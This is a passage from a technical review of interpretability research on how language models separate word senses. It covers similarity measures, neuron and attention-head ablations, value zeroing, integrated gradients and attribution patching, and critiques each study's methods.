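Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared many more models while correcting for anisotropy. They used GPT-4o to write English sentences and ChatGLM4 to write Chinese ones, ten for each of a homonym's two senses, and experts checked them. They converted cosine similarity into an angle, since the same change in cosine means a larger change in angle when two vectors are already close. In the invented example, the gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs is 7.6 degrees in layer 4 and 4.1 degrees in layer 11, which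 is much less lopsided than 0.10 and 0.02. Their disambiguation score, or D-score, is

D = adjusted same-sense similarity − adjusted different-sense similarity

where each similarity has its own random-word baseline. If the two baselines are about equal, they cancel out, and the score is just the raw gap in degrees. The table shows the layers with the highest scores in some of the larger models.

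| Model | Layers | Best for English | D | Best for Chinese | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 12 | 25.32 | 15 | 6.79 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 21 | 13.04 | 15 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48 | 15.83 | 29 | 2.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 6 | 16.87 | 24 | 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8 | 13.99 | 10 | 6.89 |

No single depth was best. In English, Llama 3.1 peaked early, similar to what Liu and colleagues found in Llama 2, but in Chinese it scored highest three quarters of the way through its layers. The Chinese scores were lower at every depth, which Ma and colleagues attribute mainly to English-heavy training data.

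They also conclude that bidirectional models represent homonyms better than much larger causal ones, because DeBERTa-v3-large beat Llama 3.1 with about a twentieth of the parameters. But a causal model's representation of a homonym cannot use cues that come after it, and some of the generated sentences probably had such cues. The comparison would be fairer if the cues came before the homonym. RoBERTa-large is also bidirectional, and it scored below Llama, so access to the whole sentence is not enough for a high score.

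Grammar accounts for part of the separation. Half of the homonyms had senses that differed in part of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb, and these almost always had higher D-scores than the rest. A model could separate the two uses of "fly" by representing one as a noun and the other as a verb, without representing what either means. In English, the influence of part of speech nearly always peaked in an earlier layer than the D-score. Ma and colleagues suggest that models rely on part of speech in lower layers and add other information in higher ones.

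### Stated similarity and measured similarity

Researchers can also ask a model to rate how similar two uses of a word are. In *Lost in Disambiguation*, Capone, Auriemma and colleagues gave 236 sentence pairs to chat versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The models explained how the two sentences used a word, then rated the similarity from 1 to 100. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62 for Llama, 0.45 for Gemma and 0.40 for Mistral. The cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences had almost no correlation with the human ratings (between −0.02 and 0.11) or with the same model's stated ratings (0.12 at most).

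Capone and colleagues doubt that anisotropy fully explains why cosine similarity did badly in all three models. Random tokens had an average similarity of 0.75 in Gemma's last layer, but only 0.23 in Llama's and 0.14 in Mistral's. But a low average doesn't rule out rogue dimensions. A dimension that is strongly positive for some tokens and strongly negative for others adds little to the average but can still determine which pairs look similar.

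The choice of states is a more likely explanation. The researchers used the last layer and the average of the last four, where a causal model's states mostly serve to predict the next token. In the closely related Llama 3.1, Ma and colleagues found the clearest separation of English senses at layer 6. The states also came from the model's own repetition of the two sentences, which let each word draw on its full context. But both sentences were already in the prompt, so each state could contain information about both uses. The near-zero correlations show that late-layer cosine is a bad guide to what these models can report about a word, but they provide little evidence about earlier layers.

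### The influence of the word itself

Two uses of "bank" start from the same vector, and each layer only adds to it, so they may stay similar however different their meanings are. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated this as part of a debate about why a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that the model has more concepts than neurons and must pack several into each one. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that many such neurons respond to a word instead, so a neuron that is active for both lenders and riversides may just be a detector for "bank".

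They tested this on 407 nouns and verbs in nine models, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. For each word they compared activations inside the feed-forward blocks, crossing two factors: whether the word was the same and whether the meaning was the same. These average similarities are invented:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different words | 0.20 | 0.10 |

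Their measure of the word's influence, R, compares two uses of one word that differ in meaning with two synonyms, and divides the difference by the full range:

R = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.6

R is positive when sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does, and it was positive at every layer of every model. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in Llama 2 13B it fell from 0.91 to a minimum of 0.25. Context therefore reduces the word's influence but doesn't eliminate it. R was computed from feed-forward activations, while most distance studies use hidden states. However, attention outputs showed the same ordering, and the hidden state is the sum of what both components add.

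The next step was to find neurons that do distinguish the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two senses by its standard deviation. They called neurons with a result above 2 "sense-selective" and active neurons with a result below 0.5 "sense-blind". Fewer than 1% of neurons were selective in any layer of the smaller models. They then ablated groups of neurons at the ambiguous word by replacing their activations with average values, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are the results for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group:

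| Ablated neurons | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the sense B neurons clearly damaged predictions for sense B and had little effect on sense A. The result for sense A is less convincing, because the change of 0.55 is smaller than the 0.64 that random neurons produced in the other direction. The paper's summary figure, that selective ablation was 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ablation, averages the two. In another test, ablating the selective neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at predicting words that fit the intended sense by 8 points from 73%, while ablating the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than one point. So GPT-2 seems to use the information in a small set of neurons that would barely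 affect an overall similarity score. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, ablating selective neurons moved the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as ablating the comparison groups.

To look for directions that encode word form, Ait Hou and Hwa also subtracted the average activation for a word's synonyms from the average for the word itself. In GPT-2, removing 20 such directions reduced the gap between same-word and synonym similarity from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. The paper describes same-word similarity as rising and synonym similarity as falling, which would have widened the gap, so its account probably contains a sign error.

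Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that ideally each represent one concept, did not remove the influence of word form. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for these words failed to distinguish the senses. Filtering out the less selective neurons raised the accuracy of a sense classifier on GPT-2 from 88.3% to 89.8%. It also made edits to the model's predictions for one sense of a word affect the other sense slightly less.

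### The influence of the rest of the sentence

The surrounding sentence can also make states similar when the meanings differ. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, wrote sets of sentences such as "We're going to the airport by coach", with "bus" or "bicycle" in place of "coach". Other sentences used "coach" and its synonyms in different contexts. The best models generally distinguished homonyms when the contexts gave enough information, but they placed words with different meanings very close together when the sentences were similar. Conversely, varied contexts can make states differ when the meaning is constant. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable states of any words, although they are not the most ambiguous words.

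Minimal pairs control for most of this, but the cue word still differs. "Fruit" and "furry" might have more in common with each other than with "wooden", and that alone could split the states at "bat" into two groups. One way to check is to put the same adjectives before an unambiguous noun. If "furry toy" and "wooden toy" are as far apart at "toy" as "furry bat" and "wooden bat" are at "bat", the distance at "bat" is not evidence of disambiguation.

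### Silhouette scores

The toolkit by Marques and colleagues replaces the average gap with a silhouette score, which measures how well a set of points falls into groups. For each use of a word, a is the mean cosine distance to other uses in the same group, and b is the mean distance to uses in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when a use is closer to the wrong group. The distances from the earlier example give a score of (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.25 in layer 4 and (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.05 = 0.40 in layer 11. Shrinking every distance by the same factor doesn't change the score, because it is a ratio. But rogue dimensions can still distort it, because it uses cosine distance.

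When a word has three or more senses, the usual silhouette score compares each point with only the nearest other group. If the electrical and financial uses of "current" lie close together, they lower each other's scores, while ocean currents look unusually distinct. Marques and colleagues avoid this by scoring two groups at a time.

The toolkit's groups come from Wikipedia categories, not sense labels. An article in a category about electricity supplies the electrical sense of "current", and an article on finance supplies the financial one. This makes the data easy to collect, but sense and topic then vary together. A word with only one meaning, such as "increase" in the sense of growth, might also split into electrical and financial groups. Scores for a few such words would show how much separation topic alone produces. The toolkit also has no significance test or minimum sample size, so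 a high score based on a handful of articles may mean very little.

### Tracing senses through learning

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, avoid measuring distance between hidden states altogether. They train a model for a few steps on one altered example and see which other sentences the change affects. For instance, they might train it to predict the nonsense word "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model represents the animal separately from the food, "glam" should become more likely in other sentences about live ducks than in sentences about dinner. For a sentence with context C, the size of the transfer is

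transfer = log [ p′(glam | C) / p(glam | C) × p(duck | C) / p′(duck | C) ]

where p is the probability before training and p′ the probability afterwards.

The researchers tested this method on the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20 with five bidirectional models. The score was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 if transfer is no stronger within a sense than between senses, and 1 if every transfer within a sense is stronger than every transfer between senses. The trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.87, and untrained copies between 0.50 and 0.56. The method beat cosine similarity in three of the five models, even though the researchers measured cosine at whichever layer worked best. In RoBERTa-large, cosine scored higher, at 0.89 to the method's 0.85.

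Rozner and Shain argue that this measures something causal, since a change to one example alters the model's behaviour on others. But the probabilities depend only on the context, because "duck" is the word to be predicted. Training on a sentence about ponds could make "glam" more likely in other sentences about ponds because the contexts are similar, even if the model has no distinct representation of the animal sense. Unambiguous words in contrasting topics would be a useful control here too.

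The method also gives one score for the whole model, because training can change the weights in every layer. Rozner and Shain suggest restricting the updates to particular layers or modules, which might show where the shared representation is. They have not tested word senses in causal models, where the cue often comes after the ambiguous word and so cannot affect its prediction.

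## Attention from the ambiguous word to the words that settle its sense

The distance between the hidden states at "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" shows that the cue word changed the state, but not how. The change must have come through attention, the only component that moves information between positions. If a head at "lamb" puts most of its attention weight on "marinated", it may well be the head that carries the information about the sense to "lamb". The model already computes these weights, so researchers can read them without training a probe or choosing a measure of distance.

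An attention weight shows only which position a head reads from. It doesn't show what information the head takes from there, or whether anything later in the model depends on it.

### Translation models attend to the ambiguous noun itself

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied German-to-English translation models in which an encoder reads the whole German sentence and a decoder writes the English one token at a time while attending to the encoder's hidden states. Tang and colleagues expected the decoder to attend more to the surrounding words when it translated an ambiguous noun such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people.

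Tang and colleagues found that their transformer's decoder attended more to the word it was translating, and less to the other words, when that word was an ambiguous noun. The average attention weight on the word being translated was 0.74 for ambiguous nouns, 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. Translations were also more accurate when this weight was higher. Tang and colleagues concluded that the encoder had already put the context into the noun's hidden state, so the decoder could find the sense there. The accuracy result is weaker support than it seems, because when the weight was below 0.3, the decoder often left the noun out of the translation, which counts as an error but isn't a wrong choice of sense.

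Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, then tested the encoder by training a classifier to decide whether a candidate translation fitted the noun in its sentence. The classifier was right 63.2% of the time when it used the noun's embedding and 97.2% when it used the state from the encoder's top layer. The second figure is probably too high. Each sentence gave about seven items, one for each candidate translation, and the researchers split the items at random between training and testing, so the classifier had probably seen most of the test sentences during training.

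The encoder's attention weights fit the classifier's results badly. In the first layer, 87% of the ambiguous nouns attended most to themselves, and most of the attention went to the context only in later layers. Judging by the classifier, however, most of the information about the sense arrived in the first layer. The researchers averaged the weights over all heads, so one head may have attended to the disambiguating word while the others attended to the noun. Looking for disambiguation in the layers with the most attention to context would therefore have missed the first layer.

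### Heads that develop as performance jumps

Rivière and Trott avoided this averaging by studying individual heads. They used Pythia, a family of causal models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers released copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when an ability appears and which heads change at the same time.

They measured performance by R², the share of the variance in the human ratings of RAW-C's noun pairs that a layer's cosine distances explain. At the best layer, R² was 15% for the 14M model, 52.4% for the 410M model and 59.8% for the 6.9B model, which did best. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64%. Increasing the size beyond 410M helped much less. The 410M model scored 92% as high as the 12B model with about 3% of its parameters.

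The layer that best matched human ratings was layer 3 of 6 in the 14M model and the last of 24 in the 410M model. The 410M result does not necessarily conflict with the Llama result, where the senses were furthest apart in early layers. As in BETO, the layer that separates senses most need not be the one that best matches human ratings.

Performance rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The 14M model had nearly reached its final score by step 2,000, while larger models kept improving.

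Next, Rivière and Trott measured how much attention each head gave from the noun to the cue. Of the 14M model's 24 heads, head (3,2), the second head in layer 3, gave the cue an average weight of 0.76 at the end of training, 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. Its weight and that of its neighbour, head (3,1), had risen at about the same time as the model's performance. The 410M model has 384 heads, and those that attended strongly to the cue were spread over many layers. The heads that tracked performance most closely were mostly in layer 1.

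This is suggestive, but many things improve early in training, so they will correlate even if one doesn't cause another. The attention of some heads explained as much as 77% of the variance in performance over training. In the 14M model, the logarithm of the training step explained about 85%, although the step count is not a mechanism for disambiguating words.

Heads that simply attend to the preceding token develop in the same period. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured this tendency in four Pythia models, using nine training runs of each with different random starting weights. For a text of n tokens, a head's score is

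previous-token attention = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ α(i, i−1), over positions i from 2 to n

On ordinary English stories, heads with high scores appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 in all four models. Rivière and Trott also found that the 14M models' preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" jumped at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. So the timing fits equally well whether heads (3,1) and (3,2) learned to find cues or learned something much more general.

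### Moving the cue

In the RAW-C noun sentences, the cue always comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the preceding token would look like a perfect disambiguation head. Rivière and Trott tried several ways to distinguish these two kinds of head.

They first subtracted each head's average attention to preceding tokens from its attention to the cue. Both candidate heads in the 14M model attended significantly more to the cue than to the average preceding token at some point in training, but only (3,2) still did at the end. In the 410M model, 11 heads met this criterion. It is fairly easy to meet because most of the preceding tokens are not adjectives, so a head that linked every noun to its adjective would meet it whether or not the noun was ambiguous.

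Inserting "kind of" or "sort of" between the cue and the noun makes the test harder. In "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,2) attended mainly to "of", while head (3,1) still attended to "friendly". Several heads in the 410M model also still attended to the cue, including some in layers 1, 6 and 24.

Finally, they changed the cue's part of speech. Some sentences used a verb, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case", and others used a noun, as in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken". In the 14M model, the heads that attended to the verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to the nouns, and most were in layer 6. The 410M model had a few heads that attended to the cue whatever its part of speech. These sentences also change the cue's position, because another word separates it from the ambiguous word. The change in position could explain why head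 (3,2) failed, but not why head (3,1) did.

| Head | More attention to the cue than to preceding tokens in general | Still attends after "sort of" | Still attends to verb and noun cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M (3,1) | Only during part of training | Yes | No, except perhaps briefly to nouns |
| 14M (3,2) | Yes | No | No |
| 410M (1,14) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rivière and Trott conclude that the heads in the 14M model probably do something simpler than disambiguation, whereas some heads in the 410M model are better candidates for a general role. That seems to describe correctly where the heads attend. But head (3,2) might import the sense even when it attends to "of", because earlier heads could have copied information about "friendly" into the state at "of" by layer 3, just as the German encoder put context into the state at the noun.

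A head that always attends to the preceding token may still help disambiguate a word. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the causal mask prevents "She", "liked" and "the" from carrying any information about "marinated", so that information can reach "lamb" only through heads that attend from "lamb" directly to "marinated". The preceding-token head could be one of them, even though it would attend the same way for any word.

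Rivière and Trott point out that they haven't tested whether their heads treat ambiguous words differently. The obvious test is to compare "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" has only one meaning. If the heads attend to "marinated" equally in both, they probably combine nouns with their modifiers in general, and settle the sense of "lamb" as a by-product. The 2019 translation study included a rough version of this comparison. Its ambiguous nouns attended less to themselves, and so more to their context, than nouns in general did. But that test set covered only 84 word senses, and its nouns may have differed from other nouns in frequency or in the sentences they appeared in. Using the same adjective before "lamb" and "pork" would remove most of those differences.

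### When a large weight carries little

A head can attend strongly to the word that settles the sense, yet its output can contain very little from that word. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a word's contribution to the output depends on the length of that vector as well as on the weight. Suppose a head gives 0.76 of its attention to "marinated" and 0.24 to "liked", and their value vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4. "Marinated" adds a vector of length 0.38 and "liked" adds one of length 0.96, so "liked" has the larger effect despite its smaller weight.

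Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that a head in BERT can give a token a large attention weight and still pass on little information from it. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give a lot of attention to the marker that separates two pieces of text, and that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on this marker and the length of its vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Where the weight was large, the vector tended to be short, so little information came through. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones.

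In causal models, the first token also often receives a large share of the attention, whatever that token is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes this token as storing surplus attention that may contribute nothing to the result. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

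Small weights can therefore mislead too. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to "She" at the start of the sentence and 0.2 to "marinated". If the value vector at "She" is one-fifth as long as the one at "marinated", the two contributions have relative sizes of 0.14 and 0.20, so the cue contributes more. A search for heads with large weights on the cue, like the one by Rivière and Trott, could easily miss this head.

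Direction also matters, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measured how much each token added to the attention output in Llama 3.1 8B, accounting for both length and direction. With the first token excluded, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in these contributions. Shrinking the first token's value vector made the model's predictions worse, so the model does use that vector.

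Even a large contribution from "marinated" might be mostly grammatical information, such as the fact that an adjective came before the noun. Finding out whether it is mostly grammar or meaning would require looking at the value vectors, and Rivière and Trott leave the value matrices to future work.

### Disabling the heads

Rivière and Trott tested whether the heads matter by disabling them and measuring performance again. They set the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys to zero. Ignoring any bias terms, every attention score is then zero, so softmax spreads attention evenly over the available positions. The head still passes on the value vectors from those positions. In a five-token sentence, the weight from "lamb" to "marinated" would fall from about 0.76 to 0.2, so the intervention weakens the connection without cutting it. In a second version, they replaced the two matrices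 with the ones the head had at training step 1, when it had learned almost nothing.

Disabling any head might do some damage, so the researchers compared the results with those from disabling control heads in the same layers. In the 14M model, the controls were the other two heads in layer 3. In the 410M model, they chose six target heads using an index that averaged five standardised scores, including how closely a head's attention tracked performance and how well the head coped with the changed sentences. Each target head had a control in the same layer with a lower score on the index.

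The table gives the extra loss from disabling the target heads, compared with the controls, estimated over the whole of training.

| Model and intervention | Extra loss in R² | Extra loss as a share of the intact model's R² |
|---|---|---|
| 14M, layer 3, weights set to zero | 0.03 | 21% |
| 14M, layer 3, weights from step 1 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 410M, average of all layers, weights set to zero | 0.001 | 0.7% |
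| 410M, average of all layers, weights from step 1 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

In the 14M model, two heads, (3,1) and (3,2), clearly account for a substantial part of the ability to disambiguate words, though that ability is fairly weak, with an R² of only 0.15 in the intact model. Disabling (3,1) did more harm early in training and disabling (3,2) did more harm later, a shift Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

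The effect in the 410M model was tiny. It was largest in the first 12 layers and absent at layer 24, where the model matches human ratings best. It was still statistically significant in most tests, but the tests appear to treat the saved copies of one model as independent observations, which would make a small effect look more certain than it is. The choice of heads may also have weakened the effect. Rivière and Trott acknowledge that the heads that handle changed sentences best may not be the most important for the original sentences, the only ones with human ratings.

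R² is based on distances between hidden states, so the 14M result shows that heads (3,1) and (3,2) help separate the senses, but it doesn't show that the model uses this separation to make predictions.

The location also varies between training runs. Rivière and Trott repeated the attention analysis on nine more versions of the 14M model, which differed only in their random starting weights. Performance jumped at about the same time in all of them, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others. The architecture and the data therefore don't determine the layer by themselves.

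### Heads that can replace one another

An attention head can matter even if removing it has no effect, because another head may do the same job. For example, if two heads both copy information from "marinated" to "lamb" and one copy is enough, removing either head alone changes nothing. Researchers would have to remove both to see that the model depends on this information.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that this kind of redundancy is common. When they individually removed each of the 96 attention heads in a translation model's encoder, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove up to 40% of the heads together without a noticeable loss in performance. Removing many more made performance drop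 sharply, so it still depended on some of the heads that had seemed dispensable individually.

Later parts of a model can also change their behaviour when a head is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated by increasing its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads in several model families, including Pythia. They compared how much a head directly raises the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

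This compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda measured next-token scores, not distances between senses, so their figures don't apply to the 410M result. But they show that a small change after removing one head is poor evidence that the head was doing little.

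Rivière and Trott think overlap between heads probably explains the small effect in the 410M model, which has 16 times as many heads as the 14M model. The effect fades in later layers, which fits this explanation because heads in those layers can still attend to the cue. The causal mask also supports it. Information from "marinated" can reach "lamb" only through attention heads, so if disabling the six best candidates one by one barely matters, either many heads carry that information or the index identified the wrong ones.

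Disabling heads in groups could help to distinguish these possibilities. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used a model's weights to find groups of heads well placed to pass information to one another. One group contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help it copy sequences from earlier in the text, and disabling the whole group removed 94.7% of that copying ability. A similar experiment on the 410M model could disable the six candidates together, then add further heads in order of their attention to the cue. Equally large groups of other heads from the same layers would serve as controls. If the fit to human ratings at layer 24 fell much faster than for the controls, the candidates would have been contributing to the fit all along, with others able to compensate when any one of them was disabled.

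## Attribution scores for tokens, heads and neurons

Rivière and Trott disabled only a few heads and measured the damage by distances between hidden states, not by the model's predictions. Attribution scores estimate how much each token, head or neuron contributed to a result, and some methods can score every component of a model at once. Several also score contributions to the prediction itself, which brings them closer to showing what the model uses.

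### Choosing the output to explain

Take the sentence "She wanted cash, so she went to the bank for a" and a second version with "exercise" in place of "cash". A model might well continue the first with "loan" and the second with "swim". A convenient output to explain is the difference between the scores, or logits, that the model gives these two words before softmax:

M = logit("loan") − logit("swim")

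M, the logit of "loan" minus the logit of "swim", equals the logarithm of P("loan") / P("swim"). A head that raises the logit of every noun equally has no effect on M, but it would get a nonzero score if the output were the logit of "loan" alone. Scores also depend on the choice of "swim". A neuron that promotes "swim" but not "walk" gets a nonzero score for this M and a score of zero for "loan" minus "walk", though both words fit the river sense.

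### What reaches the ambiguous word

Two methods score how much one position contributes to the hidden state at another, without involving M. The simpler one is the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used for BERT, the length of the weighted vector that a head adds:

score(t, j) = ‖α(t, j) · v(j) · W‖

Here W is the head's output matrix. In BERT, the length of v(j) · W typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, so taking this length into account changes the scores of most words only moderately.

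It also leaves out what "bank" already held. Residual addition carries the old state forward, and *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) takes this into account with a ratio:

mixing ratio = ‖part from other positions‖ / (‖part from other positions‖ + ‖part from the position itself‖)

The ratio was considerably lower than the 0.5 that an even split would give. Even if a head at "bank" gives nearly all its attention to "cash", most of the new state at "bank" may still come from the old one.

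Value zeroing also includes the feed-forward block. The researcher runs a layer normally and saves the state at "bank", then sets the value vectors at "cash" to zero, leaves the attention weights alone and recomputes the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the two results:

score(t, j) = 1 − cos(h(t, l), h′(t, l))

where h′(t, l) is the state without the value vectors from j. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 across the sentence. This makes words easy to compare, but it hides how much the layer changed the state overall. Rogue dimensions could also distort the scores, as they do any cosine distance.

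*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to speech recognition. The French words "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a model has to get the spelling from a cue word, such as "les" in "Elle a perdu les livres". The study used 1,000 recordings in which every model had transcribed both the homophone and the cue word correctly.

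In XLSR-53, a bidirectional model with 24 layers, the cue contributed most at layers 10, 12 and 15. A copy with random weights had low scores throughout. Probes for singular and plural improved sharply around layer 10. Silencing the cue in the recording greatly reduced the model's confidence in the right word. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and would have shown little of this.

Like the German translation models, Whisper has an encoder, here for audio, and a decoder. Silencing "les" in the audio barely affected its confidence in "livres", but blanking out "les" in the text it had already written had a much larger effect. Whisper's decoder therefore does most of the disambiguation, whereas the encoder did most of it in the translation models. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the written "les" is an easier source to use than the audio.

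This is good evidence that value zeroing can find the right layers, because the probes and the silencing test gave results that agree with it. But the ambiguity is in grammatical number, not word sense. "Les" is always plural, so the model only has to pass on one property, whereas "marinated" doesn't label "lamb" as meat in the same way.

A cue can also change a state without affecting the prediction. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) tested this by having models predict the last pronoun in biographies containing two to six words that revealed the person's gender. Value zeroing showed which cues shaped the state at the pronoun's position. A second test replaced each cue's value vector with one from a gender-swapped text and measured the drop in the pronoun's probability. In both tests, BERT relied mainly on the first cue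 and GPT-2 on the last. The agreement is encouraging, though a pronoun's gender follows from its cues much more directly than a word's sense does.

### Gradients and saturated units

The gradient of M with respect to an activation is the rate at which M would change if the activation changed slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this for every activation in the model. Multiplying the two gives a score:

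score = a · ∂M/∂a

If M depended linearly on the activation, this score would exactly equal the drop in M when the activation is set to zero. The score can be badly wrong when a unit is saturated, meaning its output has stopped responding to its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.

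Their function also works for two heads that both carry information from "cash" to "bank". Suppose heads A and B add 1.5 and 0.5 to the input x of a neuron, and

M = 4 · min(x, 1)

With "cash", x is 2 and M is 4. With "exercise", both heads add 0, so M is 0. The slope of M with respect to x is zero at x = 2, so gradient times activation gives both heads a score of 0, even though removing head A would lower x to 0.5 and M to 2.

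Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from a baseline a′ to the actual value a:

score = (a − a′) · average of ∂M/∂a on the straight line from a′ to a

With the "exercise" sentence as the baseline, the slope is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 2. Head A's score is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and head B's is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores add up to the full change in M, a property called completeness.

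| Measure | Head A | Head B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fall in M when removed from the "cash" sentence | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient estimate of that fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact rise in M when added to the "exercise" sentence | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient estimate of that rise | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Head B is redundant when head A is present and useful when head A is absent, so even exact measurements of head B's contribution differ, and there is no single correct value.

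Something similar happens when an output depends on two inputs at once. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while another method, based on Shapley values, splits it equally. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". If "loan" becomes likely only when both "cash" and "bank" are present, dividing the credit between them is subjective in the same way.

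The baseline can matter even more than the method. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros. Against that baseline, "bank" may get a high score partly because it makes "loan" more likely in almost any sentence. With the "exercise" sentence as the baseline, the input embedding of "bank" is the same in both sentences, so a − a′ is zero, "bank" scores exactly zero, and "cash" gets all the credit. To learn anything about "bank" from a minimal pair, the researcher has to score its hidden states after the first layer, where they can differ between the two sentences.

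### Attribution patching

Attribution patching combines a minimal pair with a gradient. It estimates the result of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and runs the rest of the model again. If a is an activation in the "cash" run and a′ is the same activation in the "exercise" run, the estimate is

estimated change in M = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken in the "cash" run. The two gradient rows in the table are the sizes of these estimates in the two directions.

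The main advantage of attribution patching is speed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters. Exact patching would need a separate run for each combination, whereas attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them.

Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons why the gradient-based estimate misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. An attention weight of 0.99 responds to a small change in its score only 4% as strongly as a weight of 0.5. If a head at "bank" already attends almost entirely to "cash", the estimated effect of its query and key will therefore be small, even when they matter. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

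The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a head raises M by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. They also recommend checking the highest-scoring components by exact patching.

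Saturated attention may matter less when a researcher replaces a whole hidden state instead of one query or key. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing a whole state still had 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in attention.

Attribution patching often estimates effects poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching results and were typically about twice as large as those results. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th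 by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

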